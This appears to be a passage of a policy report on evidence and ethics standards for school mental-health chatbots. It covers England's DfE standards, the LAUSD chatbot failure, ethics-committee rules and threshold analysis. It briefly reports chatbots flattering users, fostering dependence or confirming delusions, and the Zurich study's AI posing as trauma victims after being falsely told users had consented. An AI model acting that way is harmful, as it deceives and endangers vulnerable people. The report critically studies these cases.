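In January 2026, England's Department for Education added sections on emotional development, mental health and manipulation to *Generative AI*, its safety standards for generative AI products used in schools. The standards are mainly for developers and suppliers, but the department suggests that schools may also find them useful when assessing a product.

The section on emotional and social development is meant to stop pupils becoming dependent on software. Products should avoid "I think" and similar phrases, and should not have names or characters that suggest a person, except in short role-play with a teaching purpose. They should not try to form relationships with pupils or draw them into emotional topics. They should have time limits that pupils cannot override, and should alert the school's safeguarding lead to repeated personal disclosures or other worrying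 patterns.

Under the mental health section, products should detect signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, a sudden rise in requests for help, heavier use at night and repeated refusal to end a session. Responses should range from pointing the pupil to support pages to alerting the safeguarding lead, and always direct them to human help. Developers should involve child mental health experts and publish a crisis protocol. The section on manipulation rules out flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt as a motivator, and designs that prolong use.

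Most of these requirements are for features. The standards also say that suppliers should give "sufficient evidence" that a product fulfils its stated purpose and support any claims with robust, transparent evidence. They call for testing with a realistic range of users, including children, and retesting before each new version. But they don't specify a study design, comparison group or size of benefit. They come closest in the section on cognitive development, which calls for a published "child-development impact plan" with outcome measures and review dates, but that plan mainly concerns long-term harm.

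A feature can also be present but work badly. Suppose 50,000 pupils each have one conversation a week and the distress detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of those conversations. Safeguarding staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a week and might soon stop reading them carefully. A less sensitive detector would miss more pupils in trouble. The standards set no acceptable rate for either kind of error, so a school would have to ask the supplier for both rates.

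The district's coping-skills chatbot would have trouble meeting these standards. It asks an anxious pupil what she expects to go wrong, but under the standards developers should not elicit disclosures about feelings. The department seems to have had tutoring software in mind. Its caution there is easy to defend, but it leaves little room for a product whose purpose is emotional support. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many ordinary classroom tools already in schools did not yet meet the new sections either.

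### "Ed" in Los Angeles

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District unveiled Ed, a chatbot that the start-up AllHere had built for it. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", according to Education Week (2024). Pupils and parents would be able to ask about grades, attendance and bus times at any hour. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 793* also lists mental health support among Ed's intended functions.

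The contract was worth up to $6 million over five years. The district dropped AllHere about three months after the launch, having paid it $3 million, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had furloughed most of its workers, its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, had left, and a whistleblower had raised concerns about its handling of pupils' data. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. In November, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million, according to LA School Report. Their allegations included that she had falsely named New York City's schools as a customer, according to The New York Times' *Start-Up Founder Who Sold A.I. Chatbot to Schools Is Charged With Fraud* (2024).

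The affair later involved the superintendent, Carvalho. The FBI searched his home and office in February 2026, and he resigned in June. He denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he left, according to KFYI's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026).

The district's promises are much clearer than what anyone tested before the launch. No published trial seems to have supported Carvalho's prediction, and pupils had Ed too briefly to show whether it helped them. *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treats the episode as a warning against adopting new teaching methods without rigorous research. That is good advice, but a randomised trial would not have revealed that the supplier was running out of money. AllHere's investors had strong reasons to study its accounts, and they seem to have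 missed the problem too.

The sudden shutdown of a support chatbot is a risk to pupils, who may have confided in it for months. A district can reduce that risk with a contract that specifies how much notice pupils will get, what will happen to their conversations, and who will look after those who were relying on it.

### Chatbots for pupil wellbeing

Several companies sell schools chatbots for pupils' wellbeing. Alongside's app uses a cartoon llama called Kiwi to coach pupils through everyday problems, and alerts school staff to signs of serious risk. With Sonar Mental Health's chatbot, Sonny, an AI model suggests replies and human staff decide what to send. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 4,500 pupils in nine districts could use Sonny. The two products provide different amounts of human attention, so schools can't learn much about one from evidence about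 the other.

Makers of wellbeing apps tend to give buyers their own figures on use and satisfaction, an account of how clinicians helped design the app, and pupils' scores from before and after using it. Average scores can improve even if the app does nothing. Imagine 400 pupils start using an app with an average distress score of 20, and the 100 still using it in June have an average of 15. If those 100 also averaged 15 at the start, their average hasn't changed, and the apparent improvement comes only from the more distressed pupils having stopped using the app. A buyer should therefore ask for the starting scores of the pupils who stayed, and for any results from a comparison group.

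There is little independent research for schools to rely on. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of studies on generative AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers in their repository, only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence. An earlier edition published in March, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found 20 such papers, none of them about pupils in US schools. The November edition added five that were.

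The repository also collects descriptive studies and reviews, which were never meant to measure an effect, so the count of 52 doesn't mean that 97 per cent of the research failed a test. For the update, a language model screened 868 new papers and classed 201 as randomised trials or quasi-experiments. People then read 97 and accepted 32. The model may have rejected some good studies, and most of the papers were preprints that no journal had reviewed.

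Two of the accepted trials tested wellbeing tools, both with university students. In a six-week trial, a wellbeing app improved resilience and social connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In a two-week trial with 134 students, those who discussed social dilemmas with an AI companion became more socially confident than those who kept a journal. A school could reasonably run a trial with its own pupils on the strength of these results, but they are weak grounds for telling parents that a chatbot will relieve a 14-year-old's anxiety.

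The results on learning also suggest that schools shouldn't rely on satisfaction surveys. Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoyed working with AI without learning more. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that some uses looked more promising than others but almost all came with caveats.

A supplier may instead show the buyer a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of meta-analyses on AI in education, which found that all 39 were positive and that many had serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. Combining studies makes the average more precise but does not remove a bias that most of the studies share.

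### The 2026 moratoriums

In September 2026 the two largest US school districts restricted pupils' use of generative AI. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, Klein (2026) linked the decisions to growing concern that schools rely too much on technology. Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for a year for all its roughly 378,000 pupils. New York paused its use for a year for pupils up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 children.

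New York's policy for older pupils is more relevant to support tools. The city bans companion chatbots in every grade and does not allow staff to use AI to counsel a pupil in crisis (Hidalgo, 2026, *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*). It is also piloting five vetted tools in high schools, with a cap of 50,000 pupils. Assistive technology in a disabled pupil's formal support plan is exempt, so these pupils can keep tools they need to take part in lessons.

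Pressure from parents did more than any new study to bring about these limits. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that both districts had also banned ChatGPT around the end of 2022 and softened their position within a year. The new pauses will be more useful than the earlier bans if the districts decide what evidence would justify lifting them. The City of New York (2026) promised to "lead with evidence" over the coming year, but a coalition of parents, teachers and students complained that the policy had no metrics for evaluating tools.

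The high school pilot could supply some of that evidence. According to K-12 Dive, it will explore whether the tools improve pupils' outcomes. Without a comparison group, it would be hard to separate the tools' effects from the changes teenagers go through in a year anyway. The cap offers an inexpensive way to create one. If more classes apply than there are places, the city can hold a lottery and compare the classes that get a place with those that don't.

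### The case for light rules

Opponents of strict national requirements can point out that districts differ. A district that shares one counsellor among several towns may reasonably take a chance on an imperfect tool, even if a district with a counsellor in every school can wait for better evidence. Bans also have limited reach. Ross (2026) notes in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that pupils can still open ChatGPT on their own phones. If a district refuses a supervised product, some pupils may use an unsupervised one instead.

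Another argument against requiring a long trial of every product before sale is that schools might only ever buy outdated software. Several of the 2026 papers in the Stanford review tested tools that ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

These are good reasons not to require a large trial for every version of every product, but weaker reasons to ask for no evidence. A small district can choose for itself, but it rarely has anyone who can judge a supplier's statistics, and hundreds of districts would have to repeat the same work. The federal government could bear some of the cost, as proposed in a report covered by *We Need Research on AI in Schools* (Langreo, 2026). Rapid change makes old results less reliable, which is a reason to retest. Some findings should still hold after the model changes. For example, whether anxious pupils open the chatbot at all, and whether they then talk to a counsellor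 more or less often, probably depends on the school as much as on the software.

A district can also run a useful trial fairly cheaply. Suppose it picks 20 schools by lottery, gives the chatbot to ten in September and the other ten in January, and has 100 pupils in each school complete a wellbeing questionnaire in December. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another, so these 2,000 responses provide less information than 2,000 independent ones. The usual correction divides the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. If ρ is 0.02, the divisor is 2.98 and the responses are equivalent to about 670 independent ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then extend about 0.15 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The trial could distinguish a moderate benefit from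 none, but it could miss a small one.

The schools that start in January are a waitlist control group. Comparing against them may make the chatbot look more effective than it is, but the result would still be far better evidence than most districts have when they sign a contract. However, a district that studies its pupils may need parents' consent and an ethics committee's approval. It generally wouldn't need either just to hand out the chatbot, so a district in a hurry has a reason to skip the study.

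## What research ethics committees ask

If the district runs a trial of its chatbot with its own pupils, a research ethics committee may have to approve the trial before it starts. The committee decides whether researchers may ask these pupils to take the trial's risks. Its job is narrower than a regulator's or a buyer's, because it doesn't decide whether the chatbot works or is worth the money.

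### How a committee reasons

US committees apply the Common Rule, a policy on research with people that many federal departments share. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a committee can approve a study only if it finds that:

- the researchers have minimised the risks, using a sound design that exposes nobody to danger unnecessarily;
- the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits for participants and the importance of the likely knowledge;
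- the selection of participants is fair;
- participants, or people legally entitled to act for them, will give informed consent, unless the rules allow a waiver;
- where appropriate, the researchers will monitor the data for safety and protect participants' privacy.

Sound design helps protect pupils, because a trial that is too small exposes them to risk without answering its question. Fair selection would stop the district from choosing only its poorest schools on the grounds that parents there are less likely to complain. It also gives the committee a reason to question a trial that leaves out special schools for convenience. A pupil may not feel able to refuse her teacher, so a committee might want someone else to invite her to take part.

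### Minimal risk

The level of review depends heavily on whether a study involves more than "minimal risk". HHS defines minimal risk as a probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Some minimal-risk studies qualify for a quicker review by a single committee member, who can approve a study but not reject it.

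The definition does not settle whose daily life counts. A bullied pupil faces more risk every day than most children, so a committee that used her life as the standard could allow a study to expose her to more danger than anyone else. Many ethicists therefore prefer to compare a study's risks with those a healthy child faces in safe surroundings.

A researcher could argue that talking to a chatbot is now an ordinary risk of daily life, because many teenagers already talk to ChatGPT, but a common risk isn't necessarily small. The risk also depends on what the pupil talks about. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that having a chatbot pose as a trauma therapist would probably have kept one study from counting as low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. A pupil might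 well tell the district's chatbot about trauma too, such as abuse at home.

According to archived HHS guidance, safeguards can bring a study closer to minimal risk. The district could limit the chatbot to school hours and keep a counsellor nearby. This would make the trial safer, but the trial would then provide little evidence about pupils who use the chatbot alone at night.

### Four categories for research with children

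HHS has additional rules for children, known as Subpart D. A committee must place each study in one of four categories.

| Section of 45 CFR | Risk and benefit | Main further conditions | Parents' permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | None | One parent may be enough |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as with available alternatives | One parent may be enough |
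| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk, with no prospect of direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's disorder or condition, through experiences similar to those the child already has or expects | Normally both parents |
| 46.407 | Research that fits none of the other categories | It could help with a serious problem affecting children, and the HHS Secretary approves it after expert advice and public comment | Normally both parents |

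The district's trial fits best under 46.405. Pupils would use the chatbot at home, some would probably mention self-harm, and a bad reply could do more harm than they ordinarily face at school. They might also benefit directly by learning to manage anxiety. A short trial of scripted breathing exercises in class could plausibly come under 46.404 instead.

Under 46.405, the committee has to compare the chatbot with the available alternatives. The result depends on whether the alternative is a counsellor, a workbook or an unsupervised conversation with ChatGPT. The district would prefer the comparison with ChatGPT, which may be realistic for many pupils. But if a counsellor has appointments available, the committee should also compare the chatbot with seeing the counsellor.

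The comparison group needs its own justification, because a sham app offers no direct benefit and would have to meet the conditions of 46.404 or 46.406. A word game would easily count as minimal risk, but a sham chatbot that talks freely might not. Section 46.406 would then be a poor fit for pupils who have no disorder or condition to study.

Children who are capable of giving "assent" must normally do so too, which means actively agreeing rather than just not objecting. A pupil who logs in because everyone else is logging in has not clearly assented. A committee can waive parents' permission when requiring it is not a reasonable way to protect the child, as with some neglected or abused children, provided the researchers substitute another safeguard.

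The Common Rule exempts research on brief, harmless behavioural interventions from review, but only for adults, so the district could not use that exemption. Another exemption, for research on normal educational practices, does apply to children. A committee might accept it for comparing two ways of teaching fractions, but a chatbot that discusses a pupil's fears at night would be hard to describe as a normal educational practice.

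### Disabled people and impaired decision-making

HHS's research regulations have separate subparts for pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, for prisoners, and for children, but none for disabled people. In 1978 HHS's predecessor department proposed special rules for people living in institutions as "mentally disabled", but never adopted them.

The Common Rule requires extra safeguards for anyone likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, including people with impaired decision-making capacity. A committee that regularly reviews such research should also consider including a member with relevant experience. If an adult cannot consent, a legally authorised representative may consent for them, and state or local law generally determines who that is.

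This approach avoids treating disability as incapacity. A pupil who types with a head pointer may understand a study as well as her classmates, while a pupil with an intellectual disability may need simpler explanations and more time to decide. But the rules give much less detail than Subpart D does for children, so two committees could reasonably ask for quite different safeguards in the same study.

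### Protection by exclusion

Ethics committees have good reason to be wary of research in institutions. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers deliberately infected disabled children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a state institution in New York. The simplest protection against such abuse is to leave vulnerable people out of research, but then nobody learns what helps or harms them.

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of medical research ethics, was revised in 2024 to encourage the inclusion of vulnerable groups in research. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* describes "impassioned and consistent feedback" that excluding these groups by default had left enormous gaps in medical knowledge. Under the revised paragraph 19, researchers must weigh the harms of exclusion against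 those of inclusion, according to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024). The paragraph also treats vulnerability as something that can depend on a person's situation and change over time.

Paragraph 20 keeps stricter conditions for people in situations of particular vulnerability. The research must respond to their needs, and they must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include them only if the study can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen disparities. PREPARED, a European research ethics project, objected that everyone in a situation of vulnerability should benefit from the added protections, not only "some".

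The 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), require researchers to include children, and adults who cannot consent, unless there is a good scientific reason to exclude them.

The case for including vulnerable people in trials is especially strong for chatbots. A hospital can withhold a new drug from children until someone has tested it, but teenagers can already use chatbots on their phones. Excluding them from a trial protects them from the trial's risks but does little to protect them from the product's. The case for inclusion doesn't justify relaxing the rules on consent, because a school that invites students to join a trial has an authority over them that an app store doesn't.

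Researchers have traditionally tested adults before children, partly because children can't legally consent for themselves. CIOMS endorses this order only when the procedure offers the child no potential benefit, the condition also affects adults, and researchers can get the data without involving children. If a chatbot trial with adults took two years and a trial with teenagers took two more, a pupil who was 13 at the start would be 17 at the end, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. It makes more sense to begin a small, closely supervised trial with teenagers once early adult results show no serious safety problem.

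### Safety monitoring boards

Larger or riskier trials often have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent clinicians and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. The board can compare harm in the two groups even when the researchers don't know which group each participant is in, and it can recommend stopping the trial early.

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, with six serious adverse events in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group. If the chatbot made no difference, each event would be equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance of at least six of the seven occurring in the chatbot group would be 8/128, or about 6 per cent. The board might pause the trial to read the chatbot conversations from those six cases, even though the result could be due to chance.

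Boards have to be more careful when the reason for stopping a trial is that the product seems to work. If a board checks a useless product five times as data accumulate, and each check on its own has a 5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is about 14 per cent. Statisticians therefore set a stricter threshold for each early check.

A board that meets every few months cannot respond in time to a pupil in immediate danger. Discussing a hypothetical trial of a chatbot that offers cognitive behavioural therapy to adults, WCG, a company that runs ethics committees, points out that if the chatbot only gives a helpline number, the participant has to make the call. It suggests alerting the study team in real time.

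### When no committee has to look

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, although many universities apply similar rules regardless of who funds the research. A university team testing a chatbot on fifty distressed students would normally need a committee's approval or a formal exemption. A company can release the same chatbot to millions of people without either, because it is offering a product. The FDA requires committee review for most clinical studies of medical devices, including privately funded ones, but that rule doesn't cover products that aren't devices.

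The same distinction affects the district. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) says that work to improve a local process is generally not research, but may become research if it aims to apply the lessons more widely. A survey that helps the district decide whether to renew its contract might need no review, but the same survey might need it if the district plans to share the results with other districts, even though the risks to pupils would be the same.

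One reason to treat research differently is that a participant may take a risk mainly to help strangers, while a customer uses a product for her own benefit. Reviewing every software update would also be impractically slow. But the distinction is weaker for someone in distress who turns to a support tool without knowing that its maker is still finding out whether it works.

In October 2022, Koko, an online service where people give one another emotional support, let its peer supporters use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft replies that they could edit, send or reject. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reported that the test covered about 4,000 users and 30,000 messages. Koko did not have ethics approval for the test and did not need it.

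Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter in January 2023 that the messages in the test stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. Morris told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team, and that users had known about the machine's role because the sign-up process explained it and each message carried a notice. He also said the work was "exempt" from informed consent law, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology.

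Even if Morris is right about the notices, a committee would have asked how many recipients were minors, since Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* noted that Koko was promoted as particularly useful for younger users of social media. It would also have asked what the test could show. Recipients rated the AI-assisted messages more highly, and response times halved, but neither result establishes that anyone felt better a week later. Koko dropped the feature after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile". John Torous, the psychiatrist who later sat on the FDA's advisory committee, told Gizmodo that failed experiments in digital mental health tend to go unpublished, so other companies can't learn from them.

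### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They posted 1,783 AI comments, according to The Decoder. In some, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

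Unlike Koko, the researchers who ran a secret AI experiment on Reddit had gone to an ethics committee. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that such advice was not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers later admitted breaking the forum's rules against AI comments.

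The researchers also changed the study without seeking the ethics committee's approval. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* says the approved plan was for arguments based on values. The researchers then began personalising replies with an AI model's guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location. Their instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

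The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but maintained that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and pointed to the forum's reaction as evidence of harm. The lack of consent was wrong regardless of how much harm resulted, which is hard to judge because nobody seems to have systematically followed up with the people who received the comments.

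Hurst told Horizons that she would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, just as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. She would also have required them to tell participants afterwards, so that participants could withdraw their data. But she admitted that she might not have foreseen the false personas. A committee can assess only the risks it learns about or can imagine, and a chatbot can produce things that neither the committee nor the researchers expected.

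The researchers decided not to publish their results, and the committee promised stricter reviews. US committees covered by the Common Rule have stronger powers. They can reject a study or require changes to it, and researchers must get approval before changing an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard.

### Recent guidance on chatbot studies

Committees have no federal regulations specific to AI, according to CenterWatch's *Key Ways AI is Impacting IRB Review*, so universities and other organisations have been writing their own guidance. The MRCT Center framework divides the development of an AI system into discovery, translation and deployment. In WCG's example of a therapy chatbot, the developers first train it on recordings of therapy sessions, and clinicians then judge its replies in scripted conversations. Adults with mild to moderate depression or anxiety use it only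 after that, once qualified staff have screened them for suicidal thoughts.

Screening protects participants, but it limits what a trial can show about a product that anyone can download. A member of WCG's audience asked whether trials should exclude fewer people for that reason. WCG said the issue was important and that the answer depends on each study's aims. A reasonable compromise is to exclude people at high risk from the first small trial, then include them in a closely supervised trial before any release that could reach them.

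In *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026), a reviewer at Emory University giving a personal view, suggests that committees assess a technical problem by asking first whether it affects participants and then whether it could change what the committee requires. An error in old brain scans that no doctor will use is mainly a scientific problem, while a chatbot's invented advice about cancer may endanger the person reading it. Huang says committees should generally consult an AI expert when participants talk directly to a generative system with no fixed script.

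Some guidance is now quite specific about evidence. UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* tells researchers to describe:

- what evidence supports the tool's performance in the population they will study, and whether performance may differ by age, language or disability;
- how the system will handle self-harm and other emergencies, and how quickly a qualified person will review high-risk replies;
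- what results would stop the study;
- how they will keep the same version of the model, or pause enrolment if it changes materially.

UMass Lowell also warns that calling a product "wellness" is not enough if the study tests it as a treatment. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* asks how researchers will validate a tool for their study population and watch for declining performance. Michigan added questions about AI to its application form in May 2026.

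Committees may find little to build on in earlier studies. A 2026 review, *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, covered 20 studies. Only three mentioned potential harms, and none systematically audited its model's safety in high-risk situations. Nine of the 20 appeared in computer science journals or conferences, where researchers may have been more interested in whether a system could work at all.

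### Permission to begin

One argument against using ethics review as a standard for deployment is that it sets no minimum for how well a product must work. A randomised trial is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the product works, so schools that hear a maker's trial was "IRB-approved" still don't know what it found.

That objection is correct about effectiveness, but committees require other evidence. Under 46.405, they need a credible reason to expect a child to benefit. WCG says a committee should be comfortable with a chatbot's simulated conversations before approving its use with participants. A district could ask for the same evidence before any pupil uses a chatbot, even if no committee has to review its plan.

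Committees are less help in deciding whether to expand a chatbot's use. HHS tells them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. A committee reviewing a trial with 200 pupils therefore can't refuse it just because the district might treat a good result as permission to give the chatbot to all 50,000 of its pupils.

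## The three standards compared, and what should set the height of the bar

The school district could offer its coping-skills chatbot as a treatment, as a wellness or learning aid, or as part of a study, without changing the software. The choice determines who reviews the chatbot and what evidence they ask for.

| | Sold as a treatment (device regulator) | Sold as a wellness or learning aid (school buyer) | Given out in a study (ethics committee) |
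|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A medical intended use | A purchase, or in some districts any adoption | Research with people that falls under the rules |
| Evidence of benefit | Usually a controlled trial showing a clinically meaningful improvement | Often none, though some federal money requires a study or a rationale | A credible prospect of benefit, if children face more than a slight risk |
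| Evidence of safety | Hazard analysis, software tests and adverse events from the trial | Mainly checks on privacy, security and accessibility | Reasons to think the risks are small or justified, and a plan for emergencies |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The maker | Nobody by default, though the district can put it on the supplier | The researchers |
| What happens after approval | The maker reports serious problems and may need approval for changes | Whatever the contract says, often until renewal | The committee approves changes and can suspend the study until it ends |

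A pupil who gets a bad reply is in the same danger whether the chatbot is labelled "treatment" or "wellness", so a difference in risk can't explain the gap between the first two columns. To close that gap, the American Psychological Association (APA, 2025), the main US body for psychologists, asked policymakers in a health advisory for evidence-based standards for every kind of digital tool that people use for mental health, "regardless of intent". Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he would like more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

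There is a reasonable case for basing the standard on intended use. A maker that promises to treat a disorder ought to prove that its product can, while the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can't run a trial for every use people find for it. In a letter to the FDA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, urged the agency to decide whether software meets the legal definition of a device before assessing its risk. But the Chamber also warned that if a small difference in how a product is characterised leads to a very different burden, makers will design around the boundary instead of the risk. It was criticising the FDA's proposed risk grid, but the warning applies at least as well to the existing line between wellness and treatment.

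The burden of proof matters most when there is no evidence either way. The FDA will normally reject a product like this if it has had no trial, because the maker has to show that it works. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the device maker would still have to show this even if the developer of the underlying model gave the FDA a confidential file about the model. A school will often buy a product that has had no trial, and a parent who thinks it harmed her child has to find the evidence herself. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Schools could make the same argument, and they usually have less expertise than a hospital.

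### How sure is sure enough

None of these standards explains how high the bar should be. Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked on a similar problem in papers that *Threshold analysis* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) dates to 1975 and 1980. They asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient for it, if the treatment will help him if he has the disease and harm him if he doesn't.

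The same algebra works for a chatbot. Suppose it helps each user by an amount *B* if it works and harms each user by *H* if it doesn't, and that *p* is the probability that it works. The expected gain per user is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is above zero when

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

*p* must exceed 0.8 if the possible harm is four times the possible benefit, but only 0.2 if the harm is a quarter of the benefit. A district could therefore reasonably release a harmless breathing exercise on little evidence that it works.

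*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes the same threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease and *H* is how much it harms one who doesn't. Both are measured against what would have happened without treatment. For a chatbot, *B* and *H* therefore depend on what else the pupil could turn to, such as a counsellor, a friend or ChatGPT.

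The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general version of the point in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We need to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of something toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. *Inductive Risk* credits it to Rudner and to Heather Douglas, who took it up in 2000.

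Some philosophers reply that a scientist need only report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on imperfect evidence. The district doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because giving pupils a chatbot is an action, and few people think actions can be free of values. But the value judgement is easy to miss in the statistics. A researcher who calls a result significant at the 5 per cent level, for example, has also chosen how often a useless product may pass.

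The formula helps explain the table. The FDA wants a high *p*. An ethics committee can accept a lower *p* because it requires safeguards that reduce *H*. School buyers often act as if *H* were close to zero once the data are secure, which is hard to defend for a chatbot that an upset teenager uses alone at night.

### From a probability to an amount of evidence

The threshold is a level of confidence, so the amount of evidence needed to reach it depends on how confident the district is at the start. Suppose only one in five school wellbeing chatbots works, so the odds that this one does are 1 to 4. The threshold of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so the district needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 16.

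A result multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing it if the chatbot works, divided by the chance of seeing it if the chatbot doesn't:

- A good randomised trial might have an 80 per cent chance of a positive result if the chatbot works and a 2.5 per cent chance if it doesn't. A positive result multiplies the odds by 32, and *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.89.
- If the maker announced any success among ten unrelated outcomes, a useless product would pass about 22 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. The result multiplies the odds by 4.5 at most, and *p* rises to about 0.53.
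- A survey before and after a term might show improvement 90 per cent of the time if the chatbot works and 75 per cent of the time if it doesn't, because pupils often feel better once exams are over. Then *p* rises to 0.23.

On these invented but plausible numbers, only the proper trial would justify release. The starting point of one in five is also a guess, and the maker would probably suggest a more optimistic one, so the district has good reason to write down its own values of *p*, *B* and *H* before it hears the sales pitch.

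### When the harm falls on someone else

Pauker and Kassirer consider a patient who may be helped or harmed by his own treatment, but releasing a chatbot to a whole district can help one pupil and harm another. Suppose a chatbot relieves the exam stress of 9,000 pupils by one unit each and makes 100 other pupils worse by 50 units each. The net gain is 9,000 − 5,000 = 4,000 units, but the 100 pupils who were harmed get none of the benefit.

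If nobody could tell in advance who those pupils would be, each pupil might reasonably accept the gamble. But the APA gives reasons to think their identities are partly predictable. A chatbot may feed the reassurance-seeking of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, confirm the beliefs of someone prone to delusions, or replace human company for someone who is isolated. The APA argues that people who are already the most vulnerable shouldn't bear the burden of dealing with risky, unregulated tools.

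One reply is to keep the formula but apply it separately to each group and count harm more heavily. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the decision-maker cares about harm relative to benefit. If the district multiplies *H* by three, a chatbot whose possible harm is four times its benefit needs *p* above 12/13, or about 0.92, instead of 0.8. The district might then release the chatbot to most pupils while it gathers better evidence on those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. No weight will satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to harm one child to make another a little calmer, but that principle would rule out much of what schools do, including sport.

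The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It thinks the test should be whether there are adequate safeguards between the software's output and a clinical decision. That test is fair, and the district's chatbot does badly on it because at midnight nobody checks a reply before the pupil reads it.

### When there is no other help

Delay can also do harm. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes bans and universal age checks that cut children off from useful tools. The Chamber also warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access. Even the APA accepts that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people, such as those with an unsafe home or no trusted adult.

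In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) worked out how far this argument can go for drugs. A standard drug trial allows a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. They looked for the threshold that minimises the expected harm from both possible mistakes, approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they treated as having no existing therapy, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, roughly ten times the standard one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard was too lenient.

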